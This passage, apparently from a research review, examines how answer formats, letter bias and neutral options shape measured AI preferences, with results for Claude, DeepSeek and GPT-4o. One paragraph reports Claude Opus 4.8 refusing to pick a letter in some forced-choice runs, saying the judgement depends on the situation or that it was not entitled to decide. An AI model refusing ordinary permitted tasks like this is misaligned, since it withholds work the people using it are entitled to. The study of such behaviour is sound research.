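| Model | Route | Concentration | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's command-line program | 0.34 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct connection | 0.66 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's command-line program | 0.48 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct connection | 0.79 | 28% |
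| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reasoning enabled | 0.67 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General-purpose client | 0.06 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 22% |

DeepSeek's 0.06 is too low to indicate near-perfect indifference. Forty coin tosses seldom split exactly 20–20, so answering at random would give about 0.13 on average. The locked dilemmas also account for most of Opus's first result. Its concentration was 0.17 on the 11 dilemmas it answered by letter and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet's 50% is less clear, because random answers could plausibly produce nine locked dilemmas out of 18.

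For Opus and DeepSeek, the near-even results came largely from the answer letter. It is harder to say whether the later results show a preference that was there all along. A model that reasons before answering may reach a choice it would not otherwise have made, and Won and colleagues do not treat the reasoning-enabled results as the models' true values. Reasoning can explain little of the increase in concentration for Opus, because most of it came with the direct connection, where reasoning was still off, and even at the maximum setting the model reasoned on only 17.6% of prompts.

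Another approach is to change the value of one option. *Utility Engineering*, which interprets "always pick A" as indifference, gives an example in which GPT-4o chose between a sum of money and a car, with the options shown in both orders. The model chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, answered "A" in both when it was $3,000, and chose the car in both when it was $1,000.

The example shows that content can override the label, but it is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent at $3,000. A model that prefers more money to less can be exactly indifferent at only one sum, yet it may answer "A" over a range of sums. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and $4,000, the label effect must have hidden a weak preference at one or both sums. Researchers could find the two sums at which the answers start to follow the content. If the label effect is constant, the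 point of indifference lies between those sums, and the width of the range indicates how strong the label effect is.

### Disagreeing writers or missing context

If half of all writers would answer "Yes" and half "No", a base model that predicts their text correctly will give the two answers equal probability. That even split would be a fact about the writers, and one could equally call it a record of many opinions or the absence of one.

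This explanation fits the census results poorly, because the base models' adjusted answers were evenly spread on the question about recent births, where a forecast of real respondents would have been one-sided. The even spread could also mean that the models couldn't use the lettered format, so a control question with a known answer is needed. If a model reliably picks the larger of two cities but spreads its opinion answers evenly, it can use the format and the even spread must have another cause. If its answers are evenly spread on both kinds of question, its opinion answers can't be interpreted.

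*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this. It gives models pairs of items from two factual sets (populations and half-lives) and two more subjective ones (jokes and moral dilemmas). Every pair appears in both orders, with several wordings and randomised labels. The factual questions need to be easy enough for the model, because otherwise a near-uniform answer may only reflect ignorance.

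If a near-uniform answer comes from writers who disagree, the model's answers to different questions should also be correlated. Suppose half of a population supports both gun control and higher taxes, and the other half opposes both. A model that reflects this population would split 50–50 on each question. But if it answers both in one conversation, it should support higher taxes every time it has supported gun control, whereas a model answering at random would do so only half the time. The researcher has to shuffle the answer labels between questions, because otherwise a model that merely repeated its last letter would appear to hold consistent views.

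Converse applied the same idea to people when he examined how well one belief predicted another. Llama 3, a later base model, shows some sign of such structure. Its answers came closest to the views of American groups when Suh and colleagues described each group by its answer to an earlier question.

The natural way to test whether the models lacked context is to supply it. Naming a country in the prompt moved nearly all the models that Shen and colleagues tested towards that country's survey results. This would be expected if the models had lacked context, but also if they reproduce a mixture of writers, because naming a country selects some of those writers.

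Researchers can get closer to an answer by letting the model report that it lacks context. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that simulate users, adds two options to a forced choice, one for when the user is indifferent and one for when the description doesn't give enough information to tell. The researchers count the two separately and vary their order and codes so that a bias toward certain positions or labels doesn't favour either option.

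Neutral answers are harder to interpret when the answer options are less carefully designed. Another 2026 paper titled *Mind the Gap*, on models' stated and revealed preferences (not the study of Asian public opinion), adds "Equal" and "Depends" to moral dilemmas. They are always options C and D, so a bias toward the last option would inflate "Depends". That option also covers "cannot decide", which could mean that the model lacks context or that it is unable to choose. The researchers report how often models chose the two options but exclude those answers from the rankings, which therefore describe only the cases where a model took a side.

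### Training for balance

Training for balance cannot explain the near-uniform answers of base models, because they have had no such training. It is a more plausible explanation for commercial assistants, and if it is correct, they should avoid taking sides when the format allows it.

Opus 4.8 refused to give a letter in 10.3% of runs through the direct connection, even though the format offered no way to avoid choosing. It wrote that one letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that it was not entitled to decide. The other three Anthropic models never refused. When Won and colleagues added general instructions of the kind that developers give to AI agents, Opus's refusals fell from 85 in 720 runs to none.

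A researcher who used a product with similar instructions could easily miss this reluctance, because they would record only firm letter choices. Its cause is less certain. Training for balance could explain it, but a model might also reply that the answer depends on the situation because the question lacks context.

Open answers could distinguish these cases better than multiple-choice letters can. An indifferent model might write that either option is fine, one trained for balance might describe both sides, and one without enough context might request details. When Jensen and colleagues offered "None of the above", models proposed conditional cooperation, which is a fourth kind of reply: a definite view that the listed options had left out.

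### GPT-4o with and without a neutral option

A case study by Khan and colleagues shows most clearly how the answer options can affect a model's response. *Utility Engineering* had reported, from forced choices between two options, that GPT-4o values lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and her co-authors suspected that the lack of a neutral option had contributed to this result.

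Researchers asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using either a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle or a four-point scale without it. They compared every pair of the 11 countries from the original analysis in both directions, and ran each comparison three times at temperature 1.

On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons, which gave every country a score of exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, the scores differed and the countries formed a ranking.

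A researcher could report equal valuation or a hierarchy of nations from the same model, depending on whether the answer options include "No preference". The ranking may still reflect some real preference. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a bias toward low or high numbers would largely cancel out. A model with a slight preference could also choose "No preference", as a person might when two options seem nearly equal.

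However, random answers would also have produced a ranking. If GPT-4o had picked at random which country to "somewhat prefer", the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 0.07 with 60 ratings per country (calculated from the design). A ranking means little unless its gap is clearly larger than that.

The unanimous "No preference" may reflect a habit of choosing the middle option, since it was always number 3 in the middle of the list. Showing each pair in both directions does not cancel such a habit. A few comparisons with an obvious winner, such as one life against ten, would have revealed it, but Khan and colleagues describe no such control. The answer is also consistent with either indifference or training for balance, since both predict that the model will choose a neutral option when one is offered.

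Khan and colleagues tested one model and scored its answers differently from the study they question. They averaged ratings, while *Utility Engineering* fitted curves to choices between different numbers of lives and derived exchange rates between countries. A model could have no preference between one life in each country and still value lives unequally when the numbers differ. The experiment is good evidence that forcing a choice can create or exaggerate a ranking, but it does not test the exchange rates.

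### Reliability and validity

Survey researchers distinguish the reliability of an answer from its validity. For a model, an answer is reliable if it stays the same when the options are shuffled, and valid if it reflects a view. A readout that always gives an even split is perfectly reliable but not valid.

A one-sided answer can be just as empty. Imagine a model that always chooses the longer option, and ask it whether a city should close its centre to cars:

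| Options, in either order | Choice in every order |
|---|---|
| "Yes" / "No, because shops depend on drivers" | No |
| "Yes, because the air would be cleaner" / "No" | Yes |

In each row, the model passes any shuffling test, and its adjusted response has an entropy of 0. A researcher who used only the first row would report that the model firmly opposes the plan. Shuffling changes the order of the options but not their wording, so only a change in wording can reveal this habit.

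GPT-4o's preferences are a less artificial case. *Utility Engineering* found that the model's rankings of outcomes stayed very similar across seven languages, different labels such as "Red" and "Blue", different phrasings of the question, and long stretches of unrelated programming text placed before the question. This is strong evidence that the rankings are reliable. But most of these checks still forced the model to choose, so they couldn't show whether forcing a choice affected the rankings. When the experiment with the neutral option removed the forced choice, the differences between countries vanished.

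The forced ranking can still be valid for some purposes. If a hospital used a model that had to put one patient ahead of another, the model's forced choices would be the relevant behaviour. But the ranking would be a poor guide to what the model tells a user who asks whether some lives are worth more than others.

A model can have a measurable leaning even when its answers are unreliable. If it favours one option 55–45, two random draws will differ 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. A thousand draws with the options in shuffled order would still reveal the leaning. Whether that leaning counts as an opinion depends on whether it also appears elsewhere, such as in the model's open-ended answers, advice or actions.

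The evidence on that point is discouraging so far. Shen and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between survey answers and ratings of related actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) starts from highly consistent choices. In all 28 fits, a ranking of outcomes predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave models a competitive task and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one.

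The paper's subtitle calls the result a "utility-behavior gap". The gap is evidence against treating consistent choices as motives, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no preferences, because a model may do its best regardless of the reward or may not treat the promised funding as real.
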